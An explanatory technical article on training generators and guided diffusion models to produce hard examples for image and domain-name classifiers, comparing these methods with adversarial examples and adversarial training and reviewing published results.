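# Hard training examples from discriminator-guided generators, and how they relate to adversarial examples

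## Basic terms: discriminators, generators and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for "cat", "dog" and so on. It learns from labelled examples and tends to do badly on inputs unlike them, so researchers create extra training examples that target its weak spots. One way is to use feedback from a second model to train or steer a generative model, which produces new images or texts from scratch, so that the results look real but are still hard for the classifier. Another is to alter a real input slightly until the classifier gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Both ideas are described as "adversarial", which can cause confusion, and Ian Goodfellow was first author of an early paper on each in 2014.

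The target classifier is the classifier that the extra data is meant to improve. A hard example is one on which the target classifier currently has high loss or high uncertainty.

### Loss and gradients

A neural network computes its probabilities from the input and its parameters θ, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how badly the network does on an example x with correct label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

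Training lowers the average loss in small steps. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

The same calculation can be done with the parameters fixed and the input allowed to vary. For each pixel, it then gives how much the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes it efficiently. Generators, guided diffusion models and attackers all use an input gradient, but they differ in which model they compute it from and in which direction they follow it.

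### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other, a set-up now known as a GAN. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an example G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes an example and returns the probability that it came from the real data. The two share one objective:

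$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The left-hand term rises as D gives real examples probabilities nearer 1, and the right-hand term rises as D gives generated examples probabilities nearer 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. The discriminator is an ordinary two-class classifier with a cross-entropy loss, except that one of its classes comes from the generator (Goodfellow, 2017, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*).

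Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator. The training program draws a batch of real examples and a batch of noise vectors, runs the noise through the generator, and takes one or more steps that improve the discriminator. Then it draws fresh noise and takes one step that improves the generator. To do this, it computes how D's output would change with each pixel of the generated image and propagates this gradient back to the generator's parameters. The generator never receives real images, so everything it learns about them comes through the discriminator. Early in training, D's output for generated images can be so close to 0 that log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger gradient early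 on.

What is that end point? For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where the two densities describe how often x turns up among real and among generated examples. Putting this back into the objective leaves −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. So the generator does best exactly when its examples follow the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator then returns 1/2 for everything. The convergence proof assumes a generator that can represent any distribution and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks meet neither condition, and in practice GANs often oscillate.

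The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different noise vectors to nearly the same output. If the discriminator rates one kind of image as the most likely to be real, the generator can lower its loss by producing only that kind. The discriminator then learns to reject it, and the generator moves on to another. Goodfellow illustrates this with a toy dataset of several separate clusters, where the GAN cycles from one cluster to the next and never covers them all at once. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. For example, a batch may contain several views of the same dog. This is a serious problem when the images are used as training data, because a classifier learns little more from a thousand near-copies than from one image.

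A plain GAN also produces images without labels, which a classifier needs to learn. Mirza and Osindero (2014) addressed this in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* by feeding the label y to both networks. The generator computes G(z | y), and the discriminator judges whether x is a real example given y. The discriminator should now judge a 7 labelled "3" to be fake, however well drawn it is. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their generator produced digits by class, but it scored worse than an ordinary GAN on their estimate of how well the samples matched the test data (132 against 225, where higher is better). They presented it as a proof of concept.

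Even a conditional GAN has no tendency to generate hard examples, because its objective doesn't include the target classifier. In the ideal case, generated examples follow the real distribution, so a target classifier that mislabels 5% of fresh real images will also mislabel about 5% of generated ones. A generator that falls short of this ideal probably produces too many ordinary images, because variety is reduced by mode collapse and by truncation, the common practice of drawing the noise from a narrower range to get cleaner images. A GAN's generator does learn to make images that the discriminator has difficulty telling from real ones, but an ordinary picture of a cat can meet that standard. Generating images that are hard to label requires an additional reward based on the target classifier's difficulty in labelling them.

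### Diffusion models and guidance

According to *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026), diffusion models have replaced GANs as the dominant kind of image generator. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes how they work. During training, a network receives real images mixed with random amounts of noise and learns to predict the noise, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a clean image remains. Training is steadier than for a GAN because the generator isn't trained against a discriminator.

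Because the image takes shape over many steps, another model can influence it along the way. This is guidance, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, present as a way of steering generation without retraining the generator. In the classifier guidance of Dhariwal and Nichol, a classifier that can read noisy images supplies the input gradient of log p(y | x), and each sampling step shifts the image a little along it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write the resulting distribution as approximately

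$$\tilde{p}(x \mid y) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y \mid x)^{w}$$

with w setting the strength. Ordinary guidance thus favours images that the classifier recognises with confidence, in other words easy ones. In their toy case with three classes, stronger guidance pushed each class's samples away from the other classes and into a smaller region. Their own variant needs no classifier: it runs the diffusion network with and without the label and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) calls this variant the standard one. The signal can also come from a discriminator. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, trained one after the diffusion model was finished and used it to pull samples towards realism.

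### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example starts from a real input x with a known label y. The attacker keeps the classifier's parameters fixed and looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than ε. There are other ways to measure the size of a change, but this one is common for images.

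Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why such small changes matter. A linear classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions to the total mostly cancel. Their fast gradient sign method applies this idea to any network in one step by adding ε times the sign of ∇ₓL to the image. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

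One step is a crude way to maximise a curved function. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method, takes several smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit. (The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative loss, which raises the loss itself.) PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare point with much higher loss.

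The defence puts this maximisation inside the ordinary training problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the training program runs PGD against the current classifier for each batch, replaces the images with their perturbed versions, keeps the labels, and updates the parameters as usual. Each update changes the classifier slightly, so the program must run the attack again for the next batch, which takes a lot of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used the one-step attack, compared the procedure to "hard example mining" among all the noisy versions of an image. The comparison is fair, though the search always stays close to a real input.

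### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Both objectives contain a minimum and a maximum, so the formulas look similar, but the methods differ more. A GAN maximizes over the discriminator's parameters to separate real examples from generated ones, while adversarial training maximizes over the pixels of one image to make the classifier mislabel it. If a generated cat passes the discriminator, the target classifier can still label it "cat" with full confidence. A perturbed 3 that the classifier classifies as a 7 doesn't have to pass any test of realism. It only has to stay within ε of a real 3, and an unrestricted adversarial example doesn't have to do even that. Goodfellow traces the "adversarial" in GAN to game theory and remarks that one could just as well call the two networks cooperative, with the discriminator as the generator's teacher.

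Classifier guidance resembles an adversarial attack because the sampler follows a classifier's input gradient much as an attacker would. Ho and Salimans raised the possibility that this resemblance explains why guided images score well on quality measures that rely on a classifier. However, Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could strengthen the guidance by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial examples.

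### Three accuracies, and whether the label is right

A classifier can be "better" in at least three ways. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unmodified test inputs from the same source as the training data. Robust accuracy is its accuracy when an attacker may change each test input within a stated bound. Out-of-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs from a different source or in a different style, such as sketches when the training images were photographs.

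Improving one kind of accuracy can lower another. In 2017, the network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With adversarial training at ε = 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a stronger attack may lower it.

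All of this assumes that the training labels are correct. Label validity means that a generated or altered example really has the label it carries in training. Adversarial training copies the label of the original image, which is safe only when ε is small. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which has no correct label.

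A generated example has no original to copy a label from, so it is labelled with the class the user requested, even though the generator may not have produced an image of that class. Goodfellow shows images from an early GAN, trained with labels on the large photograph collection ImageNet, that were only occasionally recognisable as any particular class. Generators have improved a great deal since then, but searching for hard examples makes the problem worse. A picture of a dog labelled "cat" gives a good classifier a very high loss, so a method that looks only for high loss will pick up wrong labels along with hard examples.

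## Training a generator to produce examples a classifier finds hard

The most direct way to reward a generator for producing difficult examples is to add the target classifier to GAN training as a second opponent. *A Three-Player GAN* (Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues, 2019) does this for traffic-sign recognition. It rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real and the target classifier misclassifies, then trains the classifier on those images.

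### The three-player GAN

Training starts from a conditional GAN that already works, so the generator can draw passable signs before the classifier has any influence on it. Each round then updates the three networks in turn. The discriminator's update is the same as in an ordinary conditional GAN. For images x_g that the generator made for requested labels y_g, the generator's update lowers the batch average of

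$$\log\left(1 - D(x_g, y_g)\right) - \lambda\, L(\theta, x_g, y_g)$$

The first term is the generator's usual loss. The added second term rewards the generator for raising L, the target classifier's loss on the generated image, and λ sets the weight of that reward. The classifier's own update lowers L as usual.

The classifier therefore has to minimize the same loss that the generator maximizes. Vandenhende and colleagues arranged this by placing a gradient reversal layer, taken from Ganin and Lempitsky's work on adapting classifiers to new kinds of data, between the generator and the classifier. The layer passes the image through unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the gradient of the classifier's loss by −λ on its way to the generator. An ordinary gradient descent step on the generator's parameters then raises the classifier's loss. An attacker would use the same gradient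 with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, to change that image, but here it changes the generator and so every image the generator makes afterwards.

The weight λ grows during training, so that the generator can still find difficult images as the classifier improves. The formula in the paper gives negative values throughout, which would reward easy images, and is probably a misprint for

$$\lambda = w_c\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1\right)$$

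where p runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training and w_c is 0.1. On this reading λ starts at 0, reaches about 0.085 a quarter of the way through and levels off just below 0.1. Vandenhende and colleagues kept it well under 1 to give realism priority over difficulty.

When the discriminator rates an image as equally likely to be real or generated, D is 1/2 and the generator's first term is about −0.69. When it rejects an image outright, the term is 0. A complete loss of realism therefore raises the generator's loss by only 0.69, while the classifier's loss has no upper limit. With λ at 1, the classifier term offsets that increase once the classifier gives the requested class a probability below one half. With λ at 0.1, the probability has to fall below about 0.001. Neural networks are often overconfident enough to assign probabilities that low, so a small λ weakens the incentive to produce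 unrealistic images but doesn't remove it.

Finally, each of the classifier's training batches mixes real images, images from the current generator, and images from the generator as it was at the start. As the generator's output shifts toward new weak spots in the classifier, the current images stop covering the old ones, and a network trained only on recent data tends to lose what it learned before (catastrophic forgetting). Including the early images helps prevent this.

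### Two toy tests and one real one

Vandenhende and colleagues first tried the method on points in a plane, using two classes with Gaussian distributions that overlapped near the origin. After ordinary GAN training, they switched on the classifier term. As intended, the generator moved its points into the overlap, where a classifier has the most trouble. But the correct label is also uncertain there, and halfway between two equally common classes, no classifier can do better than chance. The reward depends only on loss, so it can't distinguish points the classifier has yet to learn from points nobody could label.

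In a second toy test, with only eight training points per class, they trained the generator against a frozen classifier and then trained a new classifier on the points it produced. They concluded that these hard points regularised the boundary between the classes, keeping it from following the few training points too closely. The evidence is a plot of three boundaries, with no error rates.

The main experiment used simulated pictures of 14 kinds of traffic sign, in clear weather and at three levels each of snow, rain and darkness. The training set had 100 images per class and condition. The images came from sequences of a camera approaching a sign, so there were few distinct scenes.

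| Source of training images | Test accuracy without real images | Test accuracy with real images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | – | 83.38% |
| Ordinary conditional GAN | 77.08% | 83.23% |
| Auxiliary classifier GAN | – | 79.23% |
| Three-player GAN | 79.83% | 85.41% |

Adding ordinary GAN images to the real training images did not improve the classifier's accuracy. Adding hard images raised it by two percentage points, which removed about an eighth of the errors. Hard images also worked better than ordinary ones when the classifier trained only on generated images. The auxiliary classifier GAN, an older design whose generator is trained to make images that are easy to classify, did worst. It also uses one network as both discriminator and classifier, which may explain some of the gap.

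The study is small, with one simulated dataset and one number per method. It reports no error bars, so some of the two-point difference could be luck. The comparison leaves out simpler remedies, such as showing the classifier its hardest real images more often. The abstract calls the classifier "more robust", but the reported test measures accuracy on ordinary images, with no attacker.

The name can also mislead, because *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) had already described a game between a generator, a discriminator and a classifier. Their goals in that game are compatible, and nothing rewards the generator for making images the classifier finds hard. The generator learns to make images for given labels, the classifier learns to label given images, and the discriminator checks the image-label pairs from both.

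### What each term prevents

*Generative Adversarial Minority Oversampling* (Mullick, Datta and Das, 2019) provides better evidence on the separate terms. It uses a similar game for datasets in which some classes are rare, and it repeats every experiment ten times. One training set had 4,000 handwritten 0s but only 40 handwritten 9s, with counts for the other digits in between, and the generator was used to add examples to the rare classes.

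A generator trained against the classifier alone, without a discriminator, produced images that all looked like 0s, whatever digit the label named. This is an extreme case of the wrong-label problem. Average accuracy per class fell from 0.88 to 0.86. Adding a discriminator made the images roughly match their labels, but they still looked unrealistic and accuracy was 0.85. A few dozen real examples of a class are apparently too few to train a good discriminator.

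Mullick and colleagues got better results by restricting what the generator could make. Their final version outputs only weighted averages of real examples from the requested class, so its outputs can approach the edge of the class but never leave the region those examples span. With the discriminator added, accuracy on the digits reached 0.89, or 0.91 with a squared-error loss. The gains were clearer on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, where the generator averaged features that a network had extracted from the photographs. The plain classifier scored 0.45. Adding the restricted generator raised this to 0.47, and adding the discriminator as well raised it to 0.49.

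In the same tables, images from an ordinary conditional GAN, trained without the classifier term, left accuracy on the digits at 0.88 and lowered it on CIFAR-10 to 0.42. Mullick and colleagues explain that such a generator mostly produces typical members of a class rather than the examples near the boundary that a classifier needs.

Making the term favour hard examples may not always help the classifier. In *Does Adversarial Oversampling Help us?*, Dam, Ferdaus and colleagues (2021) compared a generator that raises the classifier's loss with one that lowers it, on six unbalanced datasets of tabular records. The generator that lowers the loss gave better results on all six, with scores of 75.6% against 61.7% on credit records and a very small lead on diabetes data. On two of the six, the generator that raises the loss did worse than no generator. The comparison isn't clean, because the classifier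 paired with the loss-lowering generator was also trained to reject some of the generated records.

### DeepDGA: hardening a malware detector

The idea is older than the three-player GAN. Malware often contacts its operators through domain names, using a domain generation algorithm to create thousands of new ones each day. Defenders have to block all of them because the malware needs only one to work. Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, trained a GAN to generate domain names like these and used them to improve a detector.

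Anderson and colleagues began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs it, and trained it on the names of the million most popular websites. They split it in two, using the decoding half as the generator, with a new layer in front that turns 20 random numbers into a code, and the encoding half as the discriminator, with a new yes-or-no output layer on top. From then on they trained only the two new layers, and kept the generator's codes within the range that real names produce. To prevent mode collapse, they trained the discriminator on names generated in earlier rounds as well as the latest one, much as the three-player GAN later reused its early images.

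DeepDGA trains its generator without a separate classifier term. It doesn't need one because the detector and the discriminator have the same task, telling genuine domain names from machine-made ones, so a realistic name is automatically a hard one. The target classifier was a different model from the discriminator. It was a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that uses features such as a name's length and its ratio of vowels to consonants. After DeepDGA had three rounds of GAN training, the random forest detected only 48% of its names, even when the forest's training data included some of them. The forest detected 85% to 100% of the names from ten existing algorithms.

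To test whether DeepDGA's names were useful for training, Anderson and colleagues left each of the ten malware families out of the training data in turn, added 10,000 of the generated names and measured how much of the missing family the random forest caught. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of legitimate names. Detection rose by four points for three of the weaker families (from 67% to 71% in one case), barely changed for five and fell by two or three points for the other two. The average over the ten families rose from about 82% to 83%. The paper reports averages of 68% and 70%, which don't match its results for the individual families.

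They also warned that this kind of training can cause false alarms. Every DeepDGA name is correctly labelled as machine-made, but as the generator improves, the name itself contains less evidence of this. A detector that learns to flag names indistinguishable from real ones will also flag real ones.

### Searching the inputs of a finished generator

Xia, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Augmentation*, searched over the generator's input while keeping its parameters fixed. Their generator takes a brain scan and an age and returns an image of how the same brain might look at that age. The target classifier distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

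The procedure picks the 100 training images with the highest loss and gives each a random target age. It then backpropagates the classifier's loss through the frozen generator to the target age and shifts that age in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it between 60 and 90. The classifier trains for one pass on the original data plus the newly aged images, and the cycle repeats five times. Each aged image keeps its original diagnosis, assuming that changing the apparent age doesn't change whether the person has the disease.

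Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 91.1%. Xia and colleagues also tested the parts separately. Random images with random ages lowered accuracy to 87.0%, hard images with random ages gave 89.5%, and random images with searched ages gave 90.6%, so most of the gain came from searching for ages. Accuracy rose most, from 70.7% to 83.4%, for healthy people in their eighties, whose shrinking brains are easy to mistake for diseased ones. The test set had 9,600 images, but at 60 slices per scan that is only 160 scans.

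In another experiment, the classifier was trained on a misleading dataset in which all the Alzheimer's patients were under 75 and all the healthy people were over 75. Its accuracy on normal test data was 67.0%. The search raised patients' ages and lowered healthy people's ages, which supplied the missing combinations, and accuracy rose to 79.0%. Repeating the misclassified training images raised accuracy to only 67.9%, because none of them showed a patient over 75 or a healthy person under 75. However, the generators had learned from the full, unbiased data, so they added information that was missing from the classifier's training set.

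Searching over only one number leaves little room to raise the loss by making scans unrealistic. When Xia and colleagues instead trained the generator to raise the classifier's loss, with no discriminator, the scans became unrealistic and accuracy fell to 81.6%. If the available changes are bad for the task, a search for hard examples finds the worst of them. Rotating, shifting, rescaling and flipping the scans, which were already carefully aligned, cut accuracy to 71.6%, and choosing the highest-loss copy from each small batch of altered scans cut it to 57.7%.

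### Work from 2025 and 2026

These methods belong to an earlier generation of image models, but researchers still train generators against classifiers. The practice is most established in data-free distillation, where a small "student" classifier learns to copy a large "teacher" without access to the teacher's training data. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) describes the mainstream approach as training a generator to produce images on which student and teacher disagree. The student is the target classifier and the teacher supplies the labels, so even a strange image gets the label that the student is supposed to copy. Realism remains a weakness. According to *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025), early versions could not produce realistic images and risked mode collapse. Later versions train the generator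 so that its images match statistics stored in the teacher, which partly replaces a discriminator and requires no real images.

In face recognition, Suri, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis*, retrained a face generator with feedback from several recognition models. A step of projected gradient descent changes the generator's style input, which controls things like pose and lighting, so as to raise each model's loss. The main advance on the three-player GAN is a target for difficulty. If x is the original face and x′ the new one, the method maximises

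$$U = -\left|\,L(x') - \left(L(x) + \delta\right)\right|$$

which is highest when the new face is harder than the old one by exactly δ. Past that point, extra difficulty counts against the image, so the generator has less reason to produce faces that nobody could recognise.

Suri and colleagues made 20 such faces for each of 10,575 people and report that recognition models trained on them beat the baselines on several benchmarks. It is hard to see why the method merges the faces made for the different models by taking the lowest value at each pixel, since this selects the darkest pixels and does not obviously produce the hardest face. The generated set was often further from real faces, on standard measures of distance, than sets made without this feedback. Suri and colleagues interpret this as variety, but it could equally be a loss of realism.

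Reinforcement learning can adjust a diffusion model to produce images that score well on any chosen reward. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification*, used a reward that measures how a generated image would affect the classifier's training. One training step on image x changes the loss on a held-out image v by roughly

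$$-\eta\, \nabla_\theta L(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(v)$$

where η is the step size. If the two gradients point the same way, training on x helps with v. For two classes, the reward is

$$\frac{(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}}$$

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average similarities between the generated images' gradient and the gradients of held-out images from each class, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances. A high score means that the images pull strongly towards their own class and against the other. The reward never mentions difficulty, but it leads there. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu proved that the highest-scoring point is a weighted average of all the held-out points from both classes, which usually lies near the boundary. In their diffusion model, too, the generated classes moved closer together as training went on.

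The experiments used three sets of medical images, with 16 or 32 labelled training images per class. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding the generated images raised the average AUC from 0.873 to 0.894. Blanking out random patches of the real images raised it to 0.885, so a much simpler method gave most of that gain. With a second type of classifier that was not used in the reward, the generated images raised the average from 0.842 to 0.882, while blanking out patches lowered it to 0.802. Results under noise, blur and compression were better on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. The reward also relies on a separate set of labelled images, so the method needs more labels than the 16 or 32 per class in the training set.

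## Steering a diffusion model toward examples a classifier is unsure about

Retraining a generator against a classifier can make its images unrealistic, as happened with the brain scans. With a diffusion model, guidance can change the output without retraining the model. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) used guidance to train image classifiers entirely on generated images. When the classifier stops improving, their method, Deliberate Practice, generates more images of the kind the classifier is currently unsure about.

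### How Deliberate Practice works

The method needs a list of class names, an existing text-to-image diffusion model and a set of real labelled images for checking progress. The diffusion model first generates ordinary images from the class names (130,000 in one run with 100 classes). The classifier trains on these, and the training program measures its accuracy on the real images at regular intervals. If accuracy hasn't improved for a set number of checks, the program generates a new batch (64,000 images in the same run), steering each image toward high uncertainty under the current classifier. The program adds these to the old images and resumes training, and the cycle repeats. Towards the end, it stops adding images and lowers the learning rate.

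No discriminator takes part. The diffusion model keeps the images realistic, and the guidance comes from the target classifier. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p(k \mid x) \log p(k \mid x)$$

Entropy is 0 when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. With 100 classes, the maximum is about 4.6, reached when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all of them.

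This formula doesn't include the image's intended label. That gives entropy guidance one advantage over guidance that uses the loss, which rewards wrong labels. A clear picture with the wrong label has an entropy close to 0, so entropy guidance doesn't favor it. But entropy guidance doesn't prevent wrong labels either, because only the prompt ties the image to its label. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) points out that an entropy term treats all classes alike and can push a sample away from the class it should show.

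At each sampling step, the diffusion model's noise prediction provides an estimate of ∇ log p(x_t | y), the direction in which the noisy image x_t becomes a more probable image of class y. Deliberate Practice adds a second direction:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) + \omega\, \nabla H(\hat{x}_0)$$

Both gradients are with respect to x_t, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω at 0, this is ordinary sampling. The symbol x̂₀ stands for the sampler's current estimate of the finished image, which it gets by removing all the predicted noise at once:

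$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \xi_t}\;\epsilon(x_t, y)}{\sqrt{\xi_t}}$$

Here ε is the predicted noise and ξ_t is a known number that rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The estimate is necessary because the classifier was trained on clean images, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on noisy ones. Early estimates are blurry, but they show colours and rough shapes, which Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found was enough for a useful gradient.

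### Guidance as a shortcut for filtering

A more obvious way to get uncertain images is to generate a very large pool, compute the entropy of the classifier's prediction for each image, and keep the images with the highest entropy. This works but discards most of the images. Guidance approximates the same result by steering generation toward high-entropy images.

To see why, suppose the filter kept each image with probability proportional to e^{ωH(x)}, so that uncertain images were more likely to survive. The surviving images of class y would have density proportional to p(x | y) e^{ωH(x)}. The logarithm of this density is log p(x | y) + ωH(x) plus a constant, and its gradient is the sum of two directions used in the guided update. A sampler that follows this gradient draws from the filtered pool without generating the rejected images.

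Guidance only approximates a real filter, because it applies a gradual preference where a filter usually has a sharp cut-off. The exact correction for a noisy image would also average over all the finished images it could become, but Deliberate Practice uses a single blurry estimate.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared filtering with guidance on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They trained a classifier on 130,000 ordinary generated images and then added another 130,000, which were either the highest-entropy images from a pool of up to 2.4 million or images generated with guidance, with none discarded. In both versions, accuracy rose as the selection or guidance became stronger, then fell. They suggest that the most extreme images are harmful outliers. Peak accuracy was higher with guidance. A guided image took 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one, but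 filtering needed so many extra images that guidance used about a fifth as much compute for similar accuracy.

### When hard examples help in theory

To study why uncertain images might make better training data, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues analysed a simple case in which inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and labelled by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. A linear classifier trains with a squared-error loss on only the points within a certain distance of a reference boundary. This stands in for selecting by entropy, since a linear classifier is least certain near its boundary. They derived a formula for the test error when the numbers of dimensions and points are both large. It predicts that the classifier needs fewer points to reach a given accuracy if those points lie near the boundary, unless the selection is too strict.

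The reference boundary also has to stay close to the classifier's own. The classifier's boundary moves as it trains, so points that were once near it may no longer be. This is the theoretical reason for generating images in rounds.

One of the co-authors has since worked out the best possible selection for this kind of problem. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, considers P points in N dimensions, with P much larger than N, correct labels and a selector that knows the true boundary. The best strategy keeps only about 2N points, and the test error is then

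$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6\pi}} \cdot \frac{N}{P} \approx 0.23\,\frac{N}{P}$$

When training uses all P points in N dimensions, the error shrinks only as the square root of N/P. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 points, for example, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% for the full set and 0.23% for the best 200 points.

These 200 points lie in two thin bands, one on each side of the boundary and slightly away from it, so they are not quite the hardest points. The squared-error loss penalizes any output other than exactly +1 or −1, and a linear function can produce those outputs only for points at the same distance from the boundary. In the derivation, the error therefore depends on how much those distances vary. A band holding 2N points is thinnest near the boundary, where points are most crowded, but right at the boundary the distances vary a lot relative to their average. Keeping the closest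 points works nearly as well, giving 0.27 instead of 0.23.

Part of the benefit in this model comes from the squared-error loss. Dohmatob links the slow rate for the full dataset to losses of that type, and the gain could be smaller with the cross-entropy loss that image classifiers normally use.

The advice to keep hard examples reverses when data is scarce. If there are far more dimensions than points and the selector is accurate, the best strategy is to keep about the easiest 54%. Wrong labels can also reverse the advice. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) proved that with plentiful data and an accurate selector, keeping hard examples is best if the labels are correct, but keeping easy ones is best if the labels come from a slightly wrong rule. They saw a similar change on ImageNet, where they used one model both to label the images and to select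 among them. Easy examples made better training data when that model had learned from 160,000 images, and hard ones did when it had learned from 1.2 million. Correct labels are especially important for generated images, because the case for hard examples depends on the generator drawing what the prompt asked for.

### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison is with earlier synthetic datasets, which other researchers generated in full before training began. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs and four other sets: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-Sketch (sketches), ImageNet-R (renditions such as paintings and toys), and ImageNet-A (real photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong). All figures are percentages.

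| Training images | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 classes** | | | | | |
| Real, 130,000 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 37.1 | 60.8 | 33.5 |
| Earlier synthetic set, 6.5 million | 73.3 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 | 17.1 |
| Deliberate Practice, 1.9 million | 74.3 | 66.3 | 52.0 | 76.6 | 25.9 |
| **1,000 classes** | | | | | |
| Real, 1.3 million | 82.6 | 70.9 | 32.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
| Earlier synthetic set, 64 million | 54.0 | 46.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
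| Deliberate Practice, 9.1 million | 55.1 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 |

Deliberate Practice slightly beat the earlier sets with far fewer images. Even if each of its 9.1 million images had taken 1.82 times as much compute as an ordinary one, the total would have been about a quarter of the compute needed to generate 64 million ordinary images. But the gap to real data is still very large, at 14 points for 100 classes and more than 27 for 1,000. Even ordinary ImageNet photographs come from an unfamiliar source for a classifier that has seen only generated images.

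Out-of-distribution accuracy varies by test set. On sketches and renditions, classifiers trained with Deliberate Practice were more accurate than those trained on real images, but on ImageNet-A they were much less accurate. With 100 classes, they also scored six points lower on ImageNet-V2 than classifiers trained on the earlier synthetic set. Hard examples don't account for all of the advantage on renditions. With 1,000 classes, training on the earlier set already gave higher accuracy on renditions than training on real images, 52.5% to 44.6%, possibly because text-to-image models draw objects in many styles.

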